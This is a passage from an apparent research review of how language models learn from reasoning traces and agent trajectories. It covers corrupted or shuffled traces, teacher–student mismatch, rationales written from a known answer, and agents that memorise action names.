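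The random digits look like a much harsher test, since they produce statements such as "1 + 1 = 3". But random errors do not reinforce one another. If a share $c$ of the digits is replaced at random, the correct digit still appears with probability

$$(1-c) + \frac{c}{10}.$$

With $c = 0.7$, the correct digit appears with probability 0.37 and each of the nine wrong digits with probability 0.07. A student that fitted this data perfectly would still give the correct digit the highest probability, so choosing the most likely token would produce it. With $c = 1$, every digit has probability 0.1, and the student can learn only that digits are arbitrary. This may explain why the student coped with 70% corruption but collapsed to an average of 2.7, the worst result in the study, at 100%. Content clearly matters, and a student can recover it from very noisy examples as long as the errors have no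 pattern.

Errors in the reasoning itself do more damage. Chandra and colleagues had the 27-billion-parameter Gemma model write completely flawed solutions, with invented formulas and false lemmas. They mixed these in different proportions with traces from the same model that reached the right answer, then trained a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model on each mixture and tested it on MATH-500.

| Share of completely flawed traces | Accuracy |
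|---|---|
| 0% | 23% |
| 25% | 18% |
| 50% | 14% |
| 75% | 12% |
| 100% | 8% |

Before training, the same model solved 12% without any examples in its prompt, so training only on flawed reasoning made it worse. Correctness also mattered on Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines three or four given numbers to reach a target. Three students solved 34% to 38% of the puzzles after training on traces with right answers, but only 16% to 21% after training on those with wrong answers. A wrong final answer on Countdown means the sequence of operations failed, so the trace contains less sound reasoning to learn from.

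### Why the order of steps is more than style

Deleting steps is not a good test of structure on its own, because it also makes the student's answers much shorter. Replacing steps with ones from other problems largely avoids this. When Li and colleagues replaced 67% of the steps, the student wrote roughly 13,000 tokens per problem on AIME 2024, about as many as the student trained on intact traces, but solved half as many problems. Each replacement step came from a correct trace and made sense by itself. The student learned to write such steps but not to connect them. For example, it referred to approaches it had never tried and announced a "Case 2" without a "Case 1".

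A student's tolerance of wrong numbers does not show that it is only imitating the look of reasoning, because it may still have learned a useful procedure. Suppose a solver finds that $x = 7$, substitutes it into the equation, gets 15 where there should be 14, and goes back to fix a subtraction. The check helps because it comes after a possible answer and before the correction. If we shuffle the sentences, the words and calculations stay the same but the procedure no longer works. A student that has learned to check an answer once it has one, and to go back when the check fails, has learned part of how to solve problems. Li and colleagues use "structure" to mean this kind of procedure, as opposed to a stylistic habit such as writing "wait" at intervals.

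Training on damaged traces can also teach the student bad habits, which complicates the experiment. After training on fully shuffled steps, the student began over 92% of its responses with a word such as "Wait" or "Alternatively", before there was anything to reconsider. It also wrote more and used more reflective words than the student trained on intact traces. Its low score therefore reflects both the lack of ordered steps to learn from and the bad habits it learned, and we cannot separate the two effects.

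The comparison between structure and content also depends on how badly each was damaged. Shuffling a third of the steps lowered the score by 4.0 points, about the same as randomising 70% of the digits (4.3 points). Randomising all the digits did far more harm than any change to the structure. The results are good evidence that the order of steps matters, but they do not support the paper's subtitle, "Structure, not content, is what matters!"

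### What ten examples can bring out

Yang and colleagues found that training on ten worked solutions produced large gains on MATH-500, even when the answers were wrong. They also tested other kinds of damage to the solutions. Qwen2.5-Math-7B averaged 37.8 across five mathematics benchmarks before training and 64.0 after training on the undamaged solutions. It averaged 62.6 when the solutions had wrong answers, 52.4 when their steps were shuffled, 51.6 when their text was garbled, and 46.7 when the reasoning did not match the solution. Training on answers without reasoning lowered the average to 8.3.

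The gains probably come from both copying the format and eliciting mathematical ability the model already had. If so, a model without that ability should gain much less from the same ten examples.

Yang and colleagues tested this with other base models. The averages below cover six benchmarks, so the Qwen2.5-Math-7B averages differ from the figures above.

| Base model | Before training | After ten examples | Developer's instruction-tuned version |
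|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 24.1 | 46.9 | 57.2 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 34.5 | 57.3 | 61.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 42.4 | 53.0 | 57.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 3.6 | 11.2 | 38.9 |
| DeepSeek-Math-7B | 9.9 | 10.2 | 37.8 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-72B | 59.2 | 59.2 | 63.9 |

The large gains occurred mostly in small and medium-sized Qwen models. This fits the elicitation explanation, but the failure of DeepSeek-Math-7B is hard to interpret. Its scores on four of the six benchmarks changed by less than a tenth of a point, which suggests that such brief training barely altered the model. Its instruction-tuned version scored 37.8, so the base model may well have had abilities that these ten examples did not bring out.

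The baseline also varies between the paper's comparisons. The untrained Qwen2.5-Math-7B scores 21.6 on College Math in one and 37.5 in another. With the higher baseline, the gain shrinks from 26 points to 10. Putting examples in the prompt did not have the same effect as training on them. Two worked examples raised the model's OlympiadBench score from 16.6 to 29.8 but cut its GSM8K score from 57.7 to 28.1.

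More data did not help either. The model averaged 65.3 on four benchmarks with ten examples from each source and 64.2 with 2,500. Yang and colleagues take this to mean that the model had finished learning the format and that more formatted examples would not teach it to reason. A simpler possible explanation is that the model had little left to learn from its teacher, the instruction-tuned version of the same model, which averaged 66.8.

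Li and colleagues provide two more pieces of evidence for elicitation. They trained some students with LoRA, which leaves the original parameters fixed and adjusts a small set of added ones. It worked about as well as full training while changing fewer than 5% as many parameters. They also found that one attempt at an OlympiadBench problem from a fine-tuned student was about as good as the best of 2 to 16 attempts from its untrained version. Llama-3.1-8B, which rarely found a solution even in eight attempts, gained little from fine-tuning. Much of what students learned from the long traces was apparently how to reach more reliably the solutions already within their range.

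### Text that resembles the student's own

Wording can also matter because some correct solutions are written in a way that is hard for the student to predict. Chandra and colleagues compared human-written solutions with solutions from the 27-billion-parameter Gemma model. On GSM8K, the 2-billion-parameter Gemma student scored 29% after training on human solutions, 38% after training on the larger model's solutions that reached the right answer, and 40% after training on those that reached a wrong answer. Each training set had only 594 examples. Each score is the best the student reached at any point in training, so all of them are somewhat optimistic.

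The researchers attribute much of the difference to how closely the text resembles what the student would write. At the start of training on the MATH problems, the same student's loss was 0.86 on human solutions and between 0.55 and 0.59 on all the model-written sets. The researchers then had the larger Gemma model paraphrase the human solutions without adding new details. Training on the paraphrases raised the small student's MATH-500 accuracy from 17% to 20%. It raised a 9-billion-parameter student's accuracy from 30% to 37%, which was higher than the 34% that student reached when trained on the larger model's own correct solutions.

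This is better evidence that wording matters than the keyword experiments, because the paraphrases were meant to preserve the content. But they lowered perplexity by only about 3%, from 3.996 to 3.873, so resemblance as measured here may not fully explain the result. The paraphrasing model may also have made some steps clearer. Resemblance certainly isn't enough on its own, since the completely flawed traces had almost the same starting loss as the right-answer traces (0.59 against 0.57) but reduced the student's accuracy to 8%.

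*The Quality-Utility Paradox* similarly found that solutions polished by a stronger model often received higher quality ratings than a small model's own solutions but could be worse for training it. In Yang and colleagues' study, training Qwen2.5-Math-7B on ten solutions from DeepSeek-R1 lowered its average score on six benchmarks from 34.5 to 31.2, whereas training it on ten from its own instruction-tuned version raised the average to 57.3. Ten long traces in an unfamiliar style may be too few, since Hu and colleagues obtained large gains by training a larger student model on 920 DeepSeek-R1 solutions. Some students may also be too weak to learn from a correct trace at all.

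### Traces that belong to another maze

Pretrained students make these experiments hard to interpret, because nobody knows exactly what they could do beforehand. Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Semantics*, avoided this by training small models from scratch to find paths through mazes on a 30-by-30 grid. The traces came from A*, a standard search algorithm. A* keeps a list of cells to explore and always takes the one with the lowest value of

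$$f = g + h,$$

where $g$ is the number of steps taken to reach the cell and $h$ is an estimate of the distance left, here the horizontal distance to the goal plus the vertical distance. A trace records each cell when A* adds it to the list and again when A* explores it, along with both numbers. A program can therefore check every line of a model's trace.

All the models were trained on mazes with correct answers. Some training sets had no traces, some had correct traces, and some had traces from other mazes, which looked right but were unrelated to the problem. The researchers later repeated the experiment with Qwen3-8B, a pretrained model, using traces written in plain English.

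| Model and training text | Familiar type of maze | Mazes with long corridors | Open caves |
|---|---|---|---|
| From scratch, answers only | 10.0 | 0.0 | 0.1 |
| From scratch, correct traces | 79.9 | 54.0 | 0.0 |
| From scratch, swapped traces | 83.3 | 52.6 | 11.7 |
| Qwen3-8B, answers only | 99.7 | 78.2 | 61.5 |
| Qwen3-8B, correct traces | 100.0 | 99.3 | 53.4 |
| Qwen3-8B, swapped traces | 98.0 | 76.6 | 38.1 |

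For the models trained from scratch, irrelevant traces were about as good as correct ones and far better than none. Elicitation cannot explain this, because these models had no earlier training. The advantage of swapped traces was even larger when the researchers trained models on a different type of maze (89.1% against 56.2% on mazes of that type), and it persisted when they repeated the training from a different random start.

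This may be partly because correct traces are hard to write. Across all the test mazes, about 36% of the traces from the first correct-trace model contained notation errors, compared with 10% from the swapped-trace model. Such errors can lead to a wrong answer if the model relies on its trace, but not if it has learned to ignore it. This might also explain why training on a mixture of correct and swapped traces gave lower accuracy than training on either kind alone, since a model trained on both cannot distinguish the traces it should use from those it should ignore. Valmeekam and colleagues instead suggest that models benefit from any consistent pattern in the intermediate text, even a meaningless one. Neither explanation accounts for why an irrelevant trace is so much better than no trace.

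The results for Qwen3-8B, the pretrained model, differ from the others in an important way, although the researchers call them largely consistent. Swapped traces were no better than answers alone on any of these mazes. Correct traces were clearly best on the mazes with long corridors but did not help in the open caves, where training on answers alone worked best. The researchers also note that Qwen3-8B may have seen maze problems before and needed only to learn the answer format. Even so, the evidence that meaningless traces help is much weaker for pretrained models, which are the ones developers fine-tune.

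These results also seem to conflict with Li and colleagues' finding that steps from other problems do serious harm. One difference is that a swapped maze trace is a complete, orderly search of a single wrong maze, while Li and colleagues mixed steps from many problems within one trace. Their student model could also already solve many of the test problems, so training could weaken skills it already had.

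### Should people read traces as thought?

Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, draw the broad conclusion from experiments like these that people should stop treating the text before an answer as a record of how the model reached it. They argue that this text need not make sense to a reader, and that any sense it does make may be an accident of training on human writing. They do not deny that it improves accuracy.

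Much of their evidence comes from the mazes. In the models trained on correct traces, a trace's validity only imperfectly predicted whether the answer was correct, and predicted it less well on harder problems. On held-out mazes of the difficulty seen in training, 88% of correct answers came with a fully valid trace. The model solved only 16% of the hardest mazes, and 52% of those correct answers came with a fully valid trace. The same kind of model solved 5 of 100 trivial mazes with no walls in the way, often writing until it ran out of space. Valmeekam and colleagues conclude that the model had learned "the style of the algorithm without acquiring its underlying mechanisms".

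RL did not fix the invalid traces. For the model trained on the second type of maze, RL raised accuracy on that type from 56% to 89%, while the share of correct answers with valid traces fell from 81% to 43%. We would expect this when the reward depends only on the answer. Kambhampati and colleagues also describe question-answering experiments in which pretrained Llama and Qwen models did better after training on incorrect intermediate steps with correct final answers than after training on correct steps.

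The evidence shows that a model can benefit from an invalid trace, but models may still rely on valid ones. A model might follow its trace when it is useful and otherwise find the answer another way. Swapping the training data cannot test this, but researchers could edit a trace just before the model answers and see whether the answer changes. The validity test is also very strict, because one bad line among thousands makes a trace invalid even if the rest describes a sensible search. On the familiar type of maze, nearly 98% of the correct answers came with fully valid traces.

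Kambhampati and colleagues suggest that the intermediate text works like a learned addition to the prompt. For a task $T$, there may be some text $A$ for which

$$P(\text{correct} \mid T + A) > P(\text{correct} \mid T),$$

and training may teach the model to produce that text for itself. Nothing in this inequality requires $A$ to be meaningful to people. The researchers call the idea speculative, and it is too general to distinguish between the possible explanations, since a sound argument written before the answer would satisfy the inequality just as well as a string of nonsense.

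Their practical warning has more direct support. In one study they report, people who could not independently check a model's answers were more likely to accept wrong ones when they also saw the trace, or a summary of it, than when they saw the answer alone. In another of their studies, training on DeepSeek-R1's long traces produced more accurate student models than training on tidier, checkable traces, but people rated the long traces the least understandable.

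## Why can a correct rationale fail in the model that copies it?

A correct rationale can still be poor training material. It may skip steps that the student model cannot do, or depend on facts the model has not learned. Its writer may also have seen the answer beforehand, in which case the rationale can justify the answer without showing how to find it.

### Skipped steps and missing knowledge

One problem in *The Quality-Utility Paradox* requires finding whole-number ages $a$ and $k$ for which $5a = 8k + 5$, with $k$ between 13 and 18. The solution from OpenAI's GPT-5.2 uses the fact that $8k$ must be divisible by 5, so $k$ must be too, which leaves only $k = 15$ and $a = 25$. A small model instead tried values of $k$ one at a time. If a student model trained to copy GPT-5.2's solution can't follow the divisibility argument, it may learn to write similar lines in other problems without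 being able to work out what they should contain.

Small gaps add up over a long solution. Suppose a rationale skips ten steps, and the student guesses each one correctly 95% of the time. If the guesses are independent, the chance of getting all ten right is

$$0.95^{10} \approx 0.60.$$

If the teacher spells out each skipped step as three easier ones, and the student gets each of those right 99.5% of the time, the chance of getting all thirty right is $0.995^{30}$, or about 86%. The longer rationale is therefore easier for the student to follow. Both figures assume that the student never notices and corrects a mistake.

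Missing knowledge causes a different kind of error. A teacher might write, "by Fermat's little theorem, $2^{100}$ leaves remainder 1 when divided by 101". The theorem applies because 101 is prime, but the teacher doesn't say so. A student that doesn't know the theorem could copy the pattern and claim that $2^{90}$ leaves remainder 1 when divided by 91. But 91 is 7 times 13, so the theorem doesn't apply, and the remainder is actually 64.

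### Small students, long traces and strong teachers

If these gaps matter, small models should have more trouble than large ones with the same rationales. Li, Yue and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Small Models Struggle to Learn from Strong Reasoners*, using ten instruction-tuned students and the 7,500 training problems of the MATH dataset. They compared training on long traces from QwQ-32B-Preview with training on short solutions from Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, a teacher of the same size. They also compared solutions from a strong teacher, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, with those from a weak one, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct. They averaged the scores over five mathematics benchmarks.

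| Student | Long traces | Short solutions | Strong teacher | Weak teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 0.5B | 14.8 | 19.5 | 16.9 | 20.4 |
| Qwen2.5, 1.5B | 27.0 | 34.2 | 32.2 | 33.0 |
| Qwen2.5, 3B | 40.3 | 43.4 | 39.7 | 39.4 |
| Qwen2.5, 7B | 48.9 | 47.2 | 48.9 | 42.3 |
| Qwen2.5, 14B | 59.2 | 54.3 | 52.9 | 49.9 |
| Qwen2.5, 32B | 73.0 | 59.3 | 59.5 | 53.0 |
| Llama 3.2, 1B | 15.8 | 19.5 | 16.5 | 18.5 |
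| Llama 3.2, 3B | 32.5 | 33.1 | 32.8 | 31.2 |
| Llama 3.1, 8B | 35.2 | 31.5 | 25.6 | 25.1 |
| Llama 3.3, 70B | 58.2 | 54.3 | 57.6 | 53.3 |

Every student with 3 billion parameters or fewer did better with short solutions, and every larger one did better with long traces. The evidence against strong teachers is much weaker. Only the three smallest students did better with the weak teacher, one of them by less than a point, and the effect had disappeared by 3 billion parameters. Two of the five benchmarks, AIME and AMC, also have few questions. Each student trained for only two passes through the data, and more training might narrow the gaps.

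Li and colleagues suspect that small student models lack knowledge of mathematics. They found that a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model specialised in mathematics had less trouble with long traces than the general model of the same size. But the specialised model had also practised solving problems more and seen more mathematical writing, so the comparison doesn't establish that a lack of knowledge caused the general model's greater trouble.

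The paper's remedy was to mix one long trace with every four short solutions. This raised the 3-billion-parameter Qwen student's score to 45.9, compared with 40.3 for long traces alone and 43.4 for short solutions alone. Mixing outputs from strong and weak teachers in the same proportion gave 45.8. The Llama student of the same size also improved, though by less. On average, the Qwen student wrote about 3,400 tokens after training on long traces, 600 after short solutions and 1,200 after the mixture. In one example from the paper, the student trained on the mixture still tried alternative approaches, but it stopped and gave the correct answer.

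The gain is probably somewhat overstated, because the researchers picked the ratio using the same five benchmarks. The mixture beat short solutions by 2.5 points, but 1.5 of those points came from three AMC problems.

### Students that keep checking and never answer

The scores above compare types of training data, so they do not show whether long traces made small students worse. In *Marco-o1 v2*, Yin, Zhao and colleagues (2025) compared students before and after training on each of two datasets. One was Sky-T1, a public collection of traces from a QwQ model. The team built the other by having two models of about 70 billion parameters search through a tree of possible steps, such as splitting up the task, proposing a hypothesis or checking a result. The team kept paths that reached the right answer.

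| Student | MATH: before | Sky-T1 | Tree search | English instructions: before | Sky-T1 | Tree search |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2, 1B | 33.0 | 19.0 | 38.6 | 47.8 | 10.0 | 50.6 |
| Qwen2.5, 1.5B | 38.4 | 34.4 | 46.8 | 43.8 | 11.8 | 51.6 |
| Qwen2.5, 7B | 62.0 | 61.6 | 64.0 | 72.8 | 24.5 | 73.4 |
| Llama 3.1, 8B | 47.0 | 44.0 | 51.4 | 76.2 | 31.6 | 76.6 |

Training on Sky-T1 made the smallest student much worse at mathematics but barely affected the 7-billion-parameter student's mathematics. It made all four students worse at following instructions over several turns of conversation.

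Yin and colleagues call this failure "formalistic long-time thinking". In one example, a model works on a probability problem about people standing in a circle. It starts a sentence about how to count positions, gets stuck repeating part of it and never answers. In another, a model translates a Chinese greeting into English acceptably, but keeps writing "wait" and trying again until it runs out of space.

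However, most of the paper's evidence about missing answers comes from a stage after SFT called direct preference optimisation, which trains a model to favour one response over another. After SFT on the tree-search traces, the 8-billion-parameter Llama student failed to give an answer in the required format on 5.4% of MATH problems and 1.7% of the English instruction tests. After direct preference optimisation, these rates rose to 31.8% and 90.9%. The copied traces may have taught the student the habit of checking, but in these tests the later training made that habit far worse.

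### Does copied length track difficulty?

*Marco-o1 v2* suggests that students may copy a teacher's checking without learning when to stop. The comparison with human response times in *Hán Dān Xué Bù (Mimicry) or Qīng Chū Yú Lán (Mastery)?* suggests that students also copy the length of a teacher's traces but not how that length varies with difficulty. The paper tested 14 models on arithmetic, logic, relational reasoning and everyday causal judgment: DeepSeek-R1, DeepSeek-V3, six students trained on R1's traces, and six instruction-tuned counterparts without that training.

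DeepSeek-R1 had a correlation of 0.64 between length and response time. The students averaged 0.34, below their counterparts' 0.53. Copying R1's traces therefore seems to have weakened a relationship that similar models already had. The counterparts had also gone through SFT, so SFT in general is not the problem.

This measure shows how models distribute their writing across problems, not how well they reason. The students were actually more accurate than their counterparts, at 90.0% against 85.7%. A problem that is slow for a person may be easy for a model, and, as Kambhampati and colleagues argue, a trace need not record how the model reached its answer. Some of the correlation may also reflect the length of the questions. *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning* (2026) made a similar comparison on other problems and adjusted for question length,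 which alone had a correlation of 0.669 with response time. The 14-model study did not make this adjustment.

The 14-model study also concludes that students make their counterparts' answers longer by a constant factor of about 2.44, regardless of difficulty. This cannot explain the lower correlation. The study correlates the logarithm of the length $C$ with response time, and

$$\log(2.44\,C) = \log 2.44 + \log C.$$

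Adding the same number to every value leaves a correlation unchanged, so the students must have lengthened some answers much more than others. The factor comes from models' average token use divided by accuracy, so we can infer little from it about individual problems.

### Rationales written from the answer

Developers often have problems with known answers but no worked solutions. They can ask a model to solve the problems and keep its correct attempts. When the model repeatedly fails on a problem, a common fix is to show it the answer and ask for reasoning that leads there.

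Suppose the task is to factorise 8633. A writer who knows the answer can say, "Try 89. Dividing gives 97, so the factors are 89 and 97." Every statement is true, but nothing explains why anyone would try 89. A writer who had to find the factors might notice that $93^2 = 8649$, which is 16 more than 8633, and so

$$8633 = 93^2 - 4^2 = (93 - 4)(93 + 4) = 89 \times 97.$$

A program that checks only the final answer accepts both rationales, but only the second shows a student how to look for the factors of another number.

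In *Answer-Conditioned Chains of Thought Degrade Verifiable-Reasoning Distillation in Large Language Models*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) measured the damage from training a model on reasoning written with the answer already known. They had Qwen3-8B write two traces for each of 935 mathematics problems, one without seeing the answer and the other after seeing it and being told to reason towards it. All the traces reached the right answer. The researchers then trained one copy of Qwen3-8B on each set of traces.

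| Test | Trained on traces written without the answer | Trained on traces written from the answer |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 95.4 | 90.5 |
| MATH-500 | 95.1 | 78.9 |
| AIME 2024 and 2025 | 71.7 | 44.4 |

The teacher and the student were the same model, so a gap in ability or knowledge between them cannot explain the loss. Traces written from the answer were shorter, but length cannot explain the loss either, because a student trained on the other traces, cut to the same length, still scored 95.0 on MATH-500. The loss also appeared in programming, but not on multiple-choice tests of knowledge and science, where the student only had to pick an option.

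Qwen3-8B already scored 95.2 on MATH-500 before this training, so the experiment mainly shows harm to an ability the model had. A DeepSeek-R1 student with 7 billion parameters had more room to improve. Its score rose from 79.6 to 89.7 after training on traces it generated without the answer, but only to 82.4 after training on traces it generated from the answer.

The harmful traces often stated the answer near the beginning, and the student copied this habit even though it could not see the answer during the test. It also failed to finish more often, giving no answer to 7.4% of MATH-500 problems, compared with 0.4% for the other student. Seeing the answer was not the main problem, because when Lee and colleagues showed Qwen3-8B the answer but told it to derive the result first, the student scored 90.7. Two more neutral instructions gave 93.7 and 94.3.

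In a further test, the researchers took the 438 traces that stated the answer early and deleted only the line where it first appeared. Training on the edited traces gave a score of 88.8, up from 64.2. This suggests that much of the damage came from learning to state an answer too soon.

A model that is shown an answer may defend it even when the answer is wrong. *One Student, Many Teachers* (2026) gave a teacher model multiple-choice science questions with a wrong option marked as correct. In one case, the teacher argued for option A and ruled out the correct option, C. The paper argues that student models can inherit this habit of reasoning backward from a given answer, although its students learned from the teacher's token probabilities instead of ordinary SFT.

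It may seem that the writer should simply keep the answer hidden until the end. Peng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring and Mitigating Post-Hoc Rationalization in Reverse Chain-of-Thought Generation*, found that this instruction can backfire. They measured how much seeing the answer reduces the writer's uncertainty about each token of a trace with $n$ tokens:

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n}\left[H_t(\text{question}) - H_t(\text{question and answer})\right]$$

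Here $H_t$ is the entropy (uncertainty) of the writer's prediction for token $t$, given the earlier tokens and the information in brackets. A large value means that the answer strongly guided the writing. Telling the writer to hide the answer removed some of the answer's words from the trace but increased this value. The researchers think this is because a writer must keep track of the answer to avoid revealing it.

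Peng and colleagues had more success when the teacher first outlined steps such as "plan", "infer" and "check", without specific values, and then filled in the outline. When they also trained the teacher to use such outlines, students scored up to 10 points higher than they did with the method of hiding the answer.

Avoiding such rationales altogether can keep a model from improving on hard cases. *Why2Speak* (Mendi and Bent, 2026) trained a model to decide when an assistant should join a conversation, using only reasoning that had reached the right decision without the model being shown it. The training data therefore covered only cases the model could already handle, and the model did not improve on the hard ones.

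### Polished solutions that teach less

*The Quality-Utility Paradox* tests whether better-looking solutions make better training data. The researchers had Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B attempt 100,000 problems eight times each and kept one correct solution for each of the roughly 34,000 problems it solved. They also collected the dataset's reference solutions to these problems, had GPT-5.2 write new ones, and had it polish the small model's solutions. A separate 72-billion-parameter model rated the quality of each set. The researchers then trained the small model on each set and averaged its scores on five mathematics benchmarks.

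| Training solutions | Quality rating | Perplexity | Score, ordinary SFT | Score, reweighted SFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small model's own | 1.47 | 1.52 | 22.7 | 37.1 |
| Own, polished by GPT-5.2 | 1.70 | 1.85 | 19.6 | 34.1 |
| Reference solutions | 1.78 | 1.89 | 16.7 | 31.3 |
| Written by GPT-5.2 | 1.88 | 2.69 | 23.3 | 30.0 |

With reweighted SFT, the order of results is almost exactly the reverse of the quality ratings. The small model's own solutions worked best even though some contained mistakes. In the problem about ages, for instance, the model derived the wrong equation, $5a = 8k - 3$, and reached the right answer by luck when it tried $k = 16$.

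The paradox is much less clear with ordinary SFT. Training the small model on GPT-5.2's solutions worked slightly better than training it on its own, although polishing still lowered the score. Among other students trained with ordinary SFT, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model did best with its own solutions, but DeepSeek-Math-7B scored 7.5 with its own and 10.5 with GPT-5.2's.

The reweighting may explain part of the difference. It multiplies the penalty for each token by the probability the model currently gives that token, so at a probability of 0.05, the ordinary penalty of 3.00 shrinks to 0.15. This makes training more stable, but the model learns little from tokens it gives a low probability, and these are more common in another model's text than in its own. Reweighted SFT therefore somewhat favours the student's own solutions.

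The choice of problems also favours them. The small model could already solve every problem, so the experiment didn't test whether GPT-5.2's solutions could teach it to solve harder ones. The results are better evidence about strengthening an existing ability than about teaching a new one.

### Is a poor match to blame?

The paper attributes the failure to a poor match between the stronger models' writing and the student, not to any harm in the corrections themselves. To test this, the researchers asked for corrections that kept the small model's style. Corrections from Qwen2.5-Math-72B-Instruct raised the score to 39.1 with reweighted SFT, and corrections from GPT-5.2 raised it to 38.2. Both scores were higher than those for the small model's own solutions (37.1) and the polished ones (34.1), so the student could benefit from a stronger model's corrections when they were written in a familiar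 style.

Several other results support this reply and make it unlikely that rationales themselves are the problem. Long traces held back Li and colleagues' smallest students, but the 32-billion-parameter student scored almost 14 points higher with them than with short solutions. The tree-search traces in *Marco-o1 v2* came from much larger models, yet they improved the same small students that Sky-T1 had harmed. Qwen3-8B lost almost nothing when it trained on rationales it had written without seeing the answers.

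It is less clear what makes a good match. GPT-5.2's style-preserving corrections had a perplexity of 1.78, close to the 1.85 of its polished solutions, but the student scored four points higher when trained on the corrections. The corrections also received a higher quality rating, so a student does not necessarily learn less from highly rated solutions. In Li and colleagues' experiment, the 3-billion-parameter Qwen student was also the weak teacher, yet it learned no more from its own solutions than from those of the 72-billion-parameter teacher.

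Using only the student's own solutions gives a close match, but it also excludes the problems the student never solves. In *The Quality-Utility Paradox*, where the student was a small model, this meant discarding about 66,000 of the 100,000 problems. Teaching the student to solve those requires outside help, some of which will be unfamiliar to it.

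## Do agents trained on expert trajectories learn the task or the interface?

An agent's demonstrations contain commands as well as reasoning, and the student can copy both. If every demonstration from an online shop uses the command "click", one student may learn that clicking opens a product page, while another learns only that the word "click" tends to come next at that point in the text. Both students can get the same score on a test that also uses "click".

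To collect trajectories, developers usually give a strong model a task, descriptions of the available actions, and the format for calling them. The model writes an action, a program carries it out and returns an observation, and this repeats until the model finishes or runs out of steps. Developers often discard the failed attempts and fine-tune a student model on the rest. Benchmarks often reuse the same program and action names, so it is unclear from a high score whether the student understands the task or has memorised the calls.

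### Renaming the actions

Gu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *What Do Agents Learn from Trajectory-SFT*, separated learning the task from learning the interface by renaming actions in 16 environments from the AgentBench and AgentGym benchmarks. One version of each environment used synonyms, so that "search" became "query" and "click" became "select". The other used meaningless labels such as "z1" and "z2". The tasks, the descriptions of the actions and their effects stayed the same. A small program translated each new name back to the original before passing it to the environment, and rejected the old names.

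The largest drops were on AgentBench's version of WebShop, a simulated shop where the agent must find and buy a product that fits a description. The AgentLM models in the table are Llama 2 models that other researchers had fine-tuned on trajectories from AgentBench's environments.

| Agent | Original names | Synonyms | Meaningless labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentLM-7B | 55.2 | 1.3 | 2.4 |
| AgentLM-14B | 61.2 | 4.4 | 3.1 |
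| AgentLM-70B | 50.2 | 2.3 | 0.0 |
| GPT-3.5 | 46.0 | 56.4 | 50.5 |
| GPT-4o mini | 48.3 | 44.3 | 38.3 |
| GPT-5 mini | 36.2 | 34.2 | 1.3 |

The results with synonyms are the better evidence, because GPT-5 mini's scores also collapsed when the labels had no meaning. But the GPT models differ from AgentLM in many ways besides training on trajectories, and the table has no plain Llama 2 model for comparison. The drop in scores also varied between environments. On database questions, AgentLM-14B scored 38.0 with the original names and 38.3 with either set of new ones, while AgentLM-70B fell from 42.0 to 2.0 with synonyms.

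### How much of the gain survived?

The comparison on AgentGym was fairer because Gu and colleagues fine-tuned four Qwen3 and Gemma 3 models themselves and tested each one before and after. The table shows two of these models in three environments. SciWorld simulates science experiments and ALFWorld simulates household chores, both through text.

| Environment and model | Before training, original names | Before training, synonyms | After training, original names | After training, synonyms |
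|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebShop, Qwen3-8B | 10.8 | 13.3 | 86.4 | 80.4 |
| WebShop, Gemma 3 4B | 28.3 | 11.6 | 85.8 | 50.6 |
| SciWorld, Qwen3-8B | 60.1 | 55.3 | 86.2 | 67.1 |
| SciWorld, Gemma 3 4B | 48.3 | 41.9 | 82.2 | 53.0 |
| ALFWorld, Qwen3-8B | 46.0 | 47.0 | 51.0 | 36.5 |
| ALFWorld, Gemma 3 4B | 7.5 | 7.0 | 30.5 | 10.5 |

On WebShop and SciWorld, all four trained models still scored higher than their untrained versions with both kinds of new name, so some of what they had learned did not depend on the original names. The amount varied by environment. Training raised Qwen3-8B's WebShop score by about 76 points with the original names and 67 with synonyms. On SciWorld, its gain shrank from 26 points to 12. On ALFWorld, its gain of 5 points became a loss of more than 10, and the larger Qwen3 model also scored below its untrained version.

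Memorised names do not explain every loss. Training cut Qwen3-14B's score from 100 to 32 on both a maze game and Wordle, even with the original names in place. Each test has only 25 tasks, but drops that large are unlikely to be due to chance.

In the records of individual tasks, the trained agents kept using old commands after the prompt had replaced them. In one WebShop task, the prompt listed "find" and "press" as the only valid actions. The agent tried "click", received an error message with instructions to use "press", and tried "click" again. Agents in ALFWorld likewise kept using "go to" after it had been changed to "navigate to". When SciWorld's commands were replaced with synonyms, Gu and colleagues found that the trained Gemma 3 4B used an old command about 13 times per task, compared with 0.15 times before training. For Qwen3-8B, the rate rose from 0.01 to about 4.

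Untrained models almost never used the old commands. The one exception was Gemma 3 4B in a database environment where the marker that opens a block of SQL code had been renamed. The model used the old marker about seven times per task, probably because it had picked up the habit in pretraining, as that marker is common on the web.

### Measuring the preference for old names

Gu and colleagues also gave agents a free choice. They listed the old name and its synonym together, made both work, and counted how often an agent used each. From these counts they calculated a score called Interface Reliance:

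$$\mathrm{IR} = \exp\left(\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\ln\frac{n_k^{\text{old}}+1}{n_k^{\text{new}}+1}\right)$$

Here $K$ is the number of tasks, and $n_k^{\text{old}}$ and $n_k^{\text{new}}$ are the numbers of calls with old and new names in task $k$. Adding 1 to each count avoids division by zero. A score of 1 means no overall preference, and a score of 3 means the agent used the old names roughly three times as often as the new ones. The researchers ran each test with the names in both orders to cancel out any effect of which came first in the prompt.

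The logarithm keeps a few long tasks from dominating the average. If an agent makes 20 calls with old names in one task and a single call with a new name in another, the two ratios are 21 and 0.5. Their ordinary average is 10.75, which almost entirely reflects the first task. The formula gives $\sqrt{21 \times 0.5} \approx 3.2$.

On SciWorld, the four models scored between 0.2 and 0.9 before training and between 2.7 and 7.7 afterwards. The highest score in the study, 15.5, came from AgentLM-14B (which this part of the paper labels 13B) on AgentBench's version of ALFWorld. The renamed words there were "THOUGHT" and "ACTION", the headings an agent writes above its reasoning and its command, so that score measures reliance on the layout more than on the names of actions.

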